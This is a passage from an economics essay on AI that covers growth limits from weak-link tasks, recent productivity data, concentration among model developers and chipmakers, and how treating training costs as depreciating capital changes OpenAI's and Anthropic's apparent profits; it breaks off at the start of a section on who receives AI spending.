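Free copies of a model add little to output without the servers to run them, which are part of O in the downstream production function. Bontadini and colleagues put global sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, two and a half times the $72 billion that AI software and services brought in. While chips are scarce, the use of a given model can grow only if there are more chips or each chip does more work.

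Organisational capital grows even more slowly. An insurer can get access to a new model in minutes but may need years to reorganise around it, and its measured productivity can be too low during those years because of the J-curve.

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because most offices can already reach a model over the internet, whereas steam power required railways, and electricity required power stations and new factories. Bontadini and colleagues cite surveys in which 78 percent of organisations reported using AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. But these surveys count a firm as a user even if only a few employees use a chatbot to write emails, which requires no reorganisation and probably changes output very little.

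### Weak links

Even with enough chips and a perfect reorganisation, the tasks that AI cannot do would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a set of tasks that are all necessary:

Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y1, Y2 and so on are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (In the earlier formula for income shares, σ was the elasticity between AI capital and labour.) If σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Economists call such tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit total output.

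When σ is 0.5, tasks behave like steps that follow one another. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and software does the work of two of them. If software became infinitely fast, the job would still take 98 hours, so a firm could complete 100 ÷ 98 = 1.02 times as many jobs. In general, if tasks that make up a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

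The table shows the increase in GDP for two groups of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that software makes up 2 percent of GDP, and that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite, so the argument depends on how hard it is to substitute one task for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in their main calculations. Using data from 12 countries, Bontadini and colleagues found elasticities of 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. These estimates fit the weak-links argument, but they measure substitution between inputs rather than between tasks, and the data end in 2019.

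Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software added 1 point to growth every year from 2017 to 2024, or about 7 percent in seven years. In the table, even infinitely good software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Part of the difference arises because Bontadini and colleagues use a broader definition of software, with a share of 6.9 percent instead of 2. The rest arises because the table covers only tasks that software already does, while in practice software keeps taking over new ones.

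Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the American economy have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They find that most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving just as fast.

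That number is much less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task became automated, a measurement they call heroic. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87 percent figure also depends on an assumed elasticity of 0.3. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5.

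They also simulated future growth, assuming AI helps produce new ideas as well as goods. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the recent American rate, so the economy has not followed it so far.

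The two scenarios differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If AI learned to make those decisions too, some other task would become the limit.

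Computing is the best historical example of rapid technical progress without faster economic growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed near 2 percent a year. Computers, however, mostly needed people to tell them what to do. The more of that work AI can do, the less useful the history of computing is for predicting AI's effects.

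### The latest productivity figures

American productivity is growing fairly quickly. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the official figures of 8 December reported in Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). That is above the 2 percent average of 2017–24 but below the 2.78 percent a year of 1995–2003. Quarterly figures vary a great deal, and annualized growth was 2.1 percent in the second quarter and 4.9 percent in the third.

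Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the effects economists are looking for. The first estimate of growth over the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one. That difference equals the long-run effect that Bontadini and colleagues expect from AI in Europe, and is more than twice Acemoglu's estimate. An effect of 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in these data, and even a 1-point rise in growth could have many causes other than AI.

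Output per hour rises when firms use AI to do more with the same staff, but also when they buy other equipment or when weaker firms close. Reuters reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Faster productivity growth could explain that combination, but the figures do not show its cause.

Some of the growth may also come from producing AI rather than using it. Data centres and model training add to GDP, after subtracting imported equipment, and employ few people relative to their output. They can therefore raise national output per hour even if AI has not yet made the businesses that use it more productive.

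## Do high training costs and cheap copying lead to concentration?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several firms could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would double the fixed cost without supplying any more water. Training a model is a similar fixed cost. In the earlier example, a developer spent $1 billion on training and $2 on serving every million tokens. If customers want 1,000 trillion tokens, a single developer can supply them for $3 per million. Four developers with a quarter of the market each would need $6 to break even, because each would have to recover its own $1 billion training cost from a quarter of the sales.

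This advantage shrinks as the market grows. At 10,000 trillion tokens, a single developer's average cost is $2.10 and that of four equal developers is $2.40, so splitting the market raises the cost by only 14 percent. At that scale, most of the cost is chips and electricity, and four developers together need no more of those than one does. If training costs stayed the same, growing demand for AI would allow the market to support more developers.

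### Rivals that spend more as the market grows

Training costs have risen. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which pushes it towards natural monopoly. But the market was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

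In the early 1990s, the economist John Sutton explained why fixed costs might grow with the size of the market. Technology determines some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Firms choose others, such as R&D and advertising, to make customers prefer their product. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous sunk costs. In a larger market, a firm gains more from having a better product than its rivals, so they all spend more, and the higher fixed costs keep the larger market from supporting more firms.

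A simple version of the theory has N equal firms in a market where customers spend S a year. Under a standard model of competition, each firm sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that after production costs, since more competitors mean thinner margins. New firms enter until this income only just covers the fixed cost, F:

F = S ÷ N²

If technology sets F, the number of firms grows with the square root of the market. If firms choose F, each of them improves its product until another dollar of spending brings in only a dollar. Suppose that making a product 1 percent better, so that customers would pay 1 percent more for it, raises the fixed cost by β percent. Combining the two conditions gives

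β = 2 × (N − 1)² ÷ N

The size of the market has dropped out, and the number of firms depends only on how expensive quality is. If β is about 2.7, there is room for three firms however large the market becomes:

| Yearly sales in the market | Number of firms if the fixed cost stays at $1 billion | Number of firms if they choose their fixed cost | Fixed cost per firm in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
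| $9 billion | 3 | 3 | $1 billion |
| $36 billion | 6 | 3 | $4 billion |
| $144 billion | 12 | 3 | $16 billion |

The theory requires customers to respond strongly to quality, and buyers of AI models do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if three developers each had 27 percent of the market, one that moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability would see its share rise to 46 percent, while one that fell behind by the same amount would drop to 14 percent. At the recent pace of progress, 0.3 standard deviations is about three and a half months of improvement.

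However, Anthropic's computing costs have recently grown much more slowly than its sales. Under Sutton's theory, spending should eventually catch up, and the company's huge commitments to buy or lease computing capacity suggest that it might.

Korinek and Vipra discuss several other forces that could tip the market towards one developer. A single model can check computer code, plan holidays and edit text, so its developer can spread the training cost over many uses. Data from users may also help a popular model improve, although this advantage fades if each extra batch of data improves the model less. Network effects, which helped social media companies dominate their markets, are weaker for AI, since a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when others join.

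They also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. If this effect were strong, leads would tend to grow, but among released models they have tended to shrink within a year. This is only weak evidence against the feedback loop, because its effects would appear first in unreleased models that developers use internally.

### Concentration among firms that use software

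Software can also concentrate the industries that use it. In the model of De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, a firm can pay a fixed cost for software that lowers its marginal cost. If s is the fraction of the original marginal cost that remains, then

fixed cost = wage × φ × (s^−θ − 1)

The parameter θ determines how quickly further savings become expensive, and φ is higher for firms that are bad at using software. If θ is 1, a firm spends φ times the wage to halve its marginal cost, and three times as much to cut it to a quarter. Firms with a low φ therefore cut their marginal costs further than others. Some evidence that firms differ in this way comes from a study De Ridder cites, in which European workplaces became better at using information technology after American companies bought them.

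Firms in the model also do R&D to create better versions of each other's products. In earlier models of this kind, the firm with the better version always takes over the market. In De Ridder's model, the existing producer can respond by cutting its price, and the innovator wins only if

new quality ÷ old quality > innovator's break-even price ÷ existing producer's break-even price

Suppose a bakery chain with excellent software can break even at $4 a loaf, while a newcomer needs $5. To win the market, the newcomer's bread must be more than 25 percent better. If it is only 10 percent better, the chain keeps the market, nobody bakes the improved recipe, and later bakers cannot build on it.

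When a few firms that are good at using software enter the economy, growth at first speeds up because they produce more cheaply and do a lot of R&D. Later, other firms expect these leaders to undercut them, so they do less R&D and fewer new firms start. Total R&D still rises, but a small group of firms does more of it, and each firm's R&D has diminishing returns, so growth eventually falls below where it started. The slowdown depends on some firms being better at using software than others. If all firms became better at it, growth could rise.

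De Ridder estimated the model separately for the United States, with data on 11,750 listed firms, and for France, with data on about 1.1 million firms. Company accounts do not say which costs are fixed, so he calculated them from

fixed costs ÷ revenue = (1 − 1 ÷ markup) − profit rate

The markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost. A markup of 1.25 leaves a firm with 20 cents of each dollar of revenue after its marginal costs. If its profit is 5 cents, the other 15 cents must have gone to fixed costs.

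| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in fixed costs as a share of total costs | 13% to 23% (1979–2015) | 9% to 14% (1994–2016) |
| Predicted change in long-run productivity growth | −0.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Predicted change in markups | +14.6 points | +5.6 points |
| Predicted change in the entry rate of new firms | −4.6 points | −1.1 points |

For the United States, the model produces eight years of faster growth before the slowdown. Actual productivity growth fell from a long-run average of 1.3 percent a year to less than 0.5 percent in 2005–18, so the model explains at most a little over a third of the slowdown. De Ridder sees explanations based on ageing populations and low interest rates as complementary to his own. His measure of fixed costs depends on disputed estimates of markups. But when he holds markups constant in the model, the predicted slowdown is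 larger, so rising markups do not drive it.

De Ridder's model fits the users of AI better than its developers. It assumes competitors learn little from a firm's software, which is usually customised and stays inside the firm. AI developers learn a great deal from each other's models, so their improvements are more like the R&D in De Ridder's model, which later innovators build on.

Among firms that use AI, API access may reduce the advantage of large ones. A single bakery can pay by the token for the same model that a national chain uses, with no fixed cost for software. However, redesigning work around the model is still a fixed cost, and some firms will be much better at it than others. If those differences are large, AI could have the effect that De Ridder attributes to earlier software.

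### Imitation, switching and new entrants

Open-weight models weaken the case for a natural monopoly because newcomers can avoid much of the training cost. The best open-weight models have also been catching up with the frontier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the gap shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and spring 2026. At the frontier's pace of improvement, the lag fell from about nine months to between four and five.

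But free copies do not always push the price down to the cost of serving. Zhang and colleagues looked at 43 open-weight models that both the developer and at least two other companies served. In the median case, the developer charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest other company. The gap was large for Alibaba and Mistral and small for DeepSeek. Some customers evidently value the developer's own service or do not look for the lowest price.

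Customers can switch between models quite easily. On OpenRouter, they only have to change one piece of text in their software, and Zhang and colleagues cite Andrey Fradkin's finding that using several models is common there. In their data on 277 applications, a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models a week after it reached the marketplace. A full switch takes longer because customers first test a new model on their own work. About half of the eventual shift happens within five and a half weeks.

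Individuals who pay for a chatbot probably switch developers less readily than OpenRouter's customers do. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat subscription fee discourages people from signing up with several developers.

New developers can also reach the frontier if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model ranked in the top three on a leading public comparison. Attracting customers may be harder than building a good model. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though it was planning a large expansion at another site.

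### Market shares and the durability of a lead

The market for models is highly concentrated at any given time. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.33 for three equal firms. Zhang and colleagues found that the index for developers' revenue on OpenRouter averaged 0.35 in the last quarter of a sample ending in May 2026. Anthropic earned the most in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that moved between a third and two-thirds.

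But the products behind those shares kept changing, since a typical frontier version loses nearly all of its share within a year. Anthropic stayed ahead by replacing its own models. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in the sample, and the median one came out a week after a rival's frontier release.

A large market share is more worrying if its owner can stop investing and still keep it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a developer with 27 percent of the market would lose share at about 87 percent a year if it stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued. Even if all developers of proprietary models stopped improving them, each would lose share to open-weight alternatives at about 41 percent a year. These figures come from a model of demand rather than from developers that stopped, but they suggest that keeping a lead in AI models takes constant spending.

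The wider market has also changed quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. An early draft of their paper from September 2023 described GPT-4 as having a significant lead, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Anthropic was too small in 2023 to have its own entry in the spending figures, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than OpenAI's in all of 2025.

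Even so, a few developers earn most of the money. A developer whose customers are slower to switch than OpenRouter's users could also keep a lead for longer than the OpenRouter data suggest.

### Do developers invest too much or too little?

Competition to build better models can lead to too much investment, because part of what a developer earns from an improvement is profit that its rivals lose, which economists call business stealing. It can also lead to too little investment, because users get benefits from a better model that its developer cannot charge for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing is about 0.74 times as large as these uncaptured benefits, which implies that developers invest too little.

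To see where the number comes from, suppose three developers each have 27 percent of the market, other models have the remaining 19 percent, and each percentage point is worth $30 million a year in sales. One developer improves its model by about two weeks' worth of frontier progress. Their formulas then give the following yearly effects, before the cost of making the improvement:

| Effect | Value |
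|---|---|
| The developer's extra profit | +$65 million |
| Its two rivals' lost profit | −$32 million |
| Users' extra benefit | +$43 million |
| **Total** | **+$76 million** |

Business stealing is $32 million and the uncaptured benefit is $43 million, a ratio of 0.74. The total gain to everyone is about 17 percent more than the developer's own gain, so the developer has no financial reason to make some improvements whose total gain exceeds their cost.

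The ratio depends only on market shares:

business stealing ÷ uncaptured benefit = rivals' share ÷ (1 − developer's own share) = 0.54 ÷ 0.73 = 0.74

This ratio is the share of the developer's new customers who come from its two rivals. The rest come from the other models, which the calculation treats as open-weight models sold at cost, so nobody loses profit when customers leave them. Without these models, the ratio would be 1 and the two effects would cancel out.

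The formula relies on three assumptions. The first is logit demand, under which a developer that improves its model draws customers from all the alternatives in proportion to their shares. If customers of frontier models mostly choose among the three large developers, more of the gain comes from rivals and the ratio is closer to 1. The second is static pricing, under which each developer sets a model's launch price to maximise its own profit, taking its rivals' prices as given. The third is that rivals' investment strategies stay fixed.

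The 19 percent does not match the theory well either. It consists of free versions, small models and models that Zhang and colleagues could not match to benchmark results, while well-known open-weight models with paid versions count among the developers' products. This share fell after May 2025, which raised the ratio from 0.64 to 0.79. Over the longer period, open-weight models were catching up with the frontier, which, according to the theory, should have increased their share.

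The pricing assumption also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of how customers respond to prices. That estimate implies that a 1 percent price increase would reduce a typical version's sales volume by only about 0.7 percent, so the developer could earn more by charging more. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with other estimates of price sensitivity and with gross margins of 40 to 80 percent. The ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, which still supports the conclusion that developers invest too little but leaves the size of the shortfall very uncertain.

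They also simulated a race in which two developers decide each month whether to release a new model. A planner who cared about users as well as profits would release models more often than the developers did. This suggests that rivals' reactions do not reverse the result, although the simulation reached a stable outcome only for some release costs.

The case that developers invest too little would be stronger if this analysis included what they learn from each other's research, and weaker if it included any harm from developing more capable models faster.

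### Chips and cloud computing

Lasting concentration is more likely in chips than in models. A company can enter the market for AI services by downloading open weights, but to make a leading AI chip it needs a design that is expensive to develop and access to some of the world's most specialised factories. Korinek and Vipra describe a supply chain in which several stages, including chipmaking equipment, are close to monopolies.

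By an estimate from February 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. This overstates its hold on AI computing, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, one Amazon site in Indiana had chips for Anthropic with the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. Even so, Nvidia's main challengers are two of the largest companies in the world, and a small newcomer would find it very hard to do the same.

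Cloud computing is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, most of it rented. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic also rents from several companies.

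Korinek and Vipra worry that cloud companies could favour their own models, since some both supply AI developers and compete with them. A developer with several suppliers can resist this more easily, though less so when capacity is scarce. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026.

Scarce computing power could also make the market for models more concentrated. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and that their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. That could leave newcomers without enough chips to serve many customers.

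## Who earns the returns on AI capital?

A company in a concentrated market may earn monopoly profits, but it can also look more profitable than it is because its accounts leave out assets it paid for. Economists face the same ambiguity when they study whole economies. Suppose a country has an income of $1,000 billion, of which workers receive $600 billion. Its recorded capital is worth $2,500 billion and has a user cost of 12 percent, so the owners need $300 billion to cover depreciation and their required return. That leaves $100 billion attributed to neither labour nor recorded capital. *Accounting for Factorless Income* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2019) calls this remainder factorless income.

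The leftover $100 billion could be the return on capital that statisticians missed, since unrecorded assets worth $400 billion with a user cost of 25 percent would earn that amount. It could be monopoly profit, if firms charge about 11 percent more than their costs. Or investors may require a higher return than economists assumed, in which case a user cost of 16 percent on the recorded capital would account for all $400 billion of income.

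### Missing capital, monopoly profit or a higher required return

Karabarbounis and Neiman compared these explanations using American data since 1960. Economists usually base the required return on interest rates, so when rates fall, the calculated cost of capital falls and the remainder grows. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that if the remainder is all profit, profits have had a strong negative correlation with real interest rates. Profits would have risen since the early 1980s but still be lower than in the 1960s and 1970s, which doesn't fit well with the idea that market power is a recent development.

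Missing capital could explain all of the factorless income of recent decades, when firms were investing heavily in intangibles. But to explain the factorless income of the 1960s, it would have had to make up more than half of the capital stock, which Karabarbounis and Neiman found less plausible. They preferred the explanation that the required return differs from what bond rates suggest, because it implies steadier income shares and technical progress. That explanation doesn't account for why the required return moved as it did. They also compared the explanations only by how believable a history each one implies, and all three could be partly right.

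*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) finds that the decision to capitalise software, R&D and artistic originals accounts for the entire long-run fall in labour's share of American income. Suppose workers receive $65 of every $100 of output before statisticians count this investment. If firms invest $1 in intellectual property, counting it raises measured output to $101 and lowers labour's share to 64.4 percent. If the investment later grows to $6, labour's share falls to 61.3 percent, although workers still receive $65.

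This result depends on counting all of the added income as capital income. When a programmer accepts a lower salary in exchange for shares, their part of the return on the software is arguably pay for work. Much of the added income also only replaces assets that are losing value, so labour's share of income after depreciation falls by less. AI training is still too small to change the labour share much. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $110 billion for American training and research computing in 2025 is about a third of a percent of GDP, enough to lower a labour share of 60 percent by about 0.2 points.

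Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, looked at the same problem through company valuations. American companies had become worth much more than their physical capital, yet they were investing little. In simplified form, Crouzet and Eberly split the gap like this:

company value − physical capital = intangible capital + value of rents on physical capital + value of rents on intangible capital

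Rents here are income above the user cost. Suppose a company has $100 million of physical capital with a user cost of 10 percent, $60 million of intangibles with a user cost of a third, and a market value of $250 million. To cover these user costs, it must earn $10 million + $20 million = $30 million a year. If it earns $39 million, it has $9 million of rents, which are worth $90 million if investors expect them to continue forever and discount them at 10 percent. The $150 million gap between its market value and its physical capital then consists of $60 million of intangibles, $30 million of rents on physical capital and $60 million of rents on intangibles.

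An economist who ignored intangibles would count the whole $150 million as rents. Crouzet and Eberly found that the two terms involving intangibles explain a large part of the gap, especially in fast-growing industries. One of those terms is itself a rent, so a company can have both extensive intangibles and market power.

### How depreciation changes a developer's profit

Whether an AI developer's earnings are a return on capital or a rent depends heavily on how fast its models lose value. Suppose a developer has sales of $100 million, serving costs of $40 million and staff costs of $10 million. It spent $20 million on training last year and $60 million this year. Before any charge for training, it earns $50 million this year. The table charges each year's depreciation on the whole stock, including that year's spending. The depreciation rates of 96 percent for versions and 45 percent for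 carry-forward capability correspond to estimates by Zhang, Zhang and Xu.

| Treatment of training | Charge this year | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised at 33% a year, the official rate for in-house software | $24 million | +$26 million |
| One-tenth versions, the rest carry-forward capability | $35 million | +$15 million |
| Half versions, half carry-forward capability | $45 million | +$5 million |
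| Capitalised at 96% a year | $58 million | −$8 million |
| Expensed | $60 million | −$10 million |

At the 33 percent depreciation rate, the $20 million spent on training last year is now worth $13.4 million. Adding this year's $60 million gives a stock of $73.4 million, which loses $24 million in value over the year. If investors also require a 10 percent return on that stock, about $18 million is left over, which an economist might mistake for monopoly profit. At the 96 percent rate, the same developer falls about $14 million short of the return its investors require.

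The choice matters this much only because training spending is growing. If the developer kept spending $60 million a year on training and its sales stayed the same, depreciation at 33 percent would catch up with spending. Profit would fall from $26 million to $14 million the next year and $6 million the year after, and eventually turn into the same $10 million loss as under expensing. A low depreciation rate therefore makes a fast-growing developer look profitable for several years even if it never covers its costs.

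### What a version must earn

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much a version must earn to repay its training. They took its revenue four weeks after launch, expressed as a yearly rate, and compared it with the present value of all later revenue at a 10 percent discount rate. Because a version loses market share so quickly, that present value is only 0.40 times the yearly rate if the market does not grow. It rises to between 0.53 and 0.65 times the yearly rate if the market's revenue grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year, roughly as fast as the largest developers' revenue.

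Suppose training costs $1 billion and the developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. The version then needs a yearly revenue rate of

$1 billion ÷ (0.60 × 0.65) = $2.6 billion

within a month of launch, or $3.1 billion with the slower market growth. Without any market growth, it would need $4.2 billion.

The $3 billion requirement was daunting in mid-2025, when the largest developer's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 equals about $68 billion a year, so $3 billion is now less than 5 percent of a leading developer's sales. But the requirement rises in proportion to training costs, and Zhang and colleagues took their range of $0.1 billion to $1 billion for those costs from a 2024 study.

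For ten model versions with an estimated training cost, Zhang and colleagues found that lifetime revenue after serving costs ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the final training run, with a median of 2.6. Most of the cost estimates are unreliable. Final runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing in 2025, so a version with the median return would still not cover its share of that year's research. A developer has to recover the rest from later versions that use the same methods and data.

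### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Zhang and colleagues applied different depreciation rates to the 2025 finances of OpenAI and Anthropic. They started with revenue, subtracted the cost of inference computing, and then subtracted depreciation on model capital. The results, in billions of dollars, do not include staff or other costs:

| Treatment of research computing | OpenAI: depreciation | OpenAI: result | Anthropic: depreciation | Anthropic: result |
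|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions (3.2 log points a year) | 6.8 | −3.2 | 3.1 | −1.6 |
| Half versions, half carry-forward capability (0.65) | 5.3 | −1.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| One-tenth versions, the rest carry-forward capability (0.65) | 4.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| All at the official software rate (0.40) | 2.9 | +0.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 |

Both companies move from a shortfall to a surplus as the depreciation rate falls. The third row is close to where they switch. Both would roughly break even if carry-forward capability lost value at 0.5 log points a year, the low end of the range that Zhang and colleagues measured.

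OpenAI's result also depends on its free users, who accounted for $3.5 billion of its $8.0 billion inference bill. Without that cost, it has a surplus in every row. OpenAI had to pay for the computing even if free service can be seen as an investment in future customers, much like advertising that builds a brand. Leaving the cost out altogether would treat the resulting customer base as an asset that never depreciates.

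### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's results have since improved enough that it has a surplus on this measure at any depreciation rate. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its computing and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion. Even if all its new models had become worthless immediately, it would have had $14.4 billion left before staff and other costs.

After those costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the nine months, according to Sacra. That figure treats training as a running cost. Suppose instead that 60 percent of the computing expense created models, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, and that this spending grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for Anthropic's computing as a whole. The formula for steady growth then gives these operating results:

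| Treatment of model spending | Operating result, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expensed, as in the company's accounts | −$1.3 billion |
| All versions (3.2) | +$2.2 billion |
| One-tenth versions, the rest carry-forward capability (0.6) | +$6.2 billion |
| All at the official software rate (0.40) | +$7.5 billion |

Even at the fastest depreciation rate, Anthropic has a surplus if more than about 22 percent of its computing expense went into creating models. But this surplus, like that of the developer in the example, depends on growth. If its spending on models levelled off, depreciation at the version rate would rise to match that spending within about a year.

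The loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan reports that without these charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second. Leaving out the donations makes sense for judging the return on models, but leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify, because employees who receive shares are getting part of that return.

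Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. The net loss therefore mostly reflects investors' optimism about Anthropic and is not a useful measure of what its models earn.

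OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that the latter figure is adjusted and derived from profit margins reported in the *Wall Street Journal*.

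Capitalising OpenAI's training would probably not remove this loss. The company's costs were about $21 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing spending triples each year. Even at the official software rate, OpenAI would break even only if about $15 billion of its costs were spending on new models. In 2025, research computing was only about a quarter of its costs. At the version rate, the amount needed would exceed its total costs.

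### What investors expect

Investors value Anthropic at many times what it has spent on models. In October 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Even if Anthropic spent as much on computing in 2024 as in 2025, its total from 2023 to September 2026 was less than $35 billion, including the cost of serving customers. If all of that spending had gone into creating models, and none of them had lost value, model capital would still be under 2 percent of the expected valuation.

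In Crouzet and Eberly's terms, very little of the company's value can be intangible capital at cost, unless its staff's know-how and customer relationships are worth far more than its models. Most of the value must be expected rents, including rents on models the company has not yet trained. Those expectations may be wrong, and the valuation was a forecast made before the company had set a share price.

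### Cheaper AI and labour's share of income

Whether capital owners gain at workers' expense depends on whether total spending on AI rises or falls as it gets cheaper, since firms will use more of it but pay less for each unit. In the framework of Bontadini and colleagues, AI's income rises relative to labour's if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, is above 1, and falls if σ is below 1.

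Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI for every $90 of wages, and the user cost of AI falls by half while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the firm uses four times as much AI per worker at half the price, so it spends $20 on AI for every $90 of wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much per worker and spends $7. The table shows AI's share of the two costs combined:

| Fall in the user cost of AI | AI's share if σ = 2 | AI's share if σ = 0.5 |
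|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 3% |

Labour's share of income could fall much more than it could rise, because AI's share starts out small. Suppose AI capital earns 1.2 percent of a country's income and labour earns 60 percent, and the user cost of AI falls by 90 percent. With other capital's share unchanged, labour's share would drop to 51 percent if σ is 2, but would rise to only 60.8 percent if σ is 0.5. Labour's share can't rise by more than the 1.2 percentage points that AI's owners receive at the start.

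Bontadini and colleagues estimated elasticities from data up to 2019, and all of them are below 1. They left out the software industry, where substitution might work differently.

| Inputs compared | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| All capital and labour | 0.54 |
| Computers, communications equipment and software, against everything else | 0.82 |
| Software alone, against everything else | 0.39 |

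With more than two inputs, a fall in the price of computers can also change how much a firm spends on buildings or training. The Morishima elasticity allows for this by measuring how the ratio of two inputs responds to the price of one of them after the firm has adjusted all the others. The estimated elasticities ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. For labour relative to digital equipment and software, the estimate was 0.59 when the price of the digital inputs changed, so a 10 percent fall in that price raises labour's share of costs by about 4 percent relative to the digital share.

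Bontadini and colleagues then projected income shares over 40 years. If the price of digital capital falls by 10 percent a year, digital capital's share of income reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. Labour's share rises more if digital prices fall by 20 percent a year and the prices of other intangibles fall by 10 percent. Digital capital's share reaches zero partly because, in the equation used, a steady price decline subtracts about the same amount from the share every year. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, the share would shrink but never reach zero.

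The estimates fit the technology of the time, when software mostly helped people do their jobs, but are a weaker guide to AI that can do an entire job. The draft acknowledges that if AI takes over tasks that now need human judgement, the elasticities could rise above 1, and labour's share would then fall. It also argues that treating cloud services as a running cost and using price indexes that miss quality improvements biases the estimates downwards. An elasticity below 1 is the better guess for the AI that most firms use today, but relying on it for systems that can replace workers outright would be risky.

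### Chips, weights and customers

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of who receives the money that customers spend on AI:

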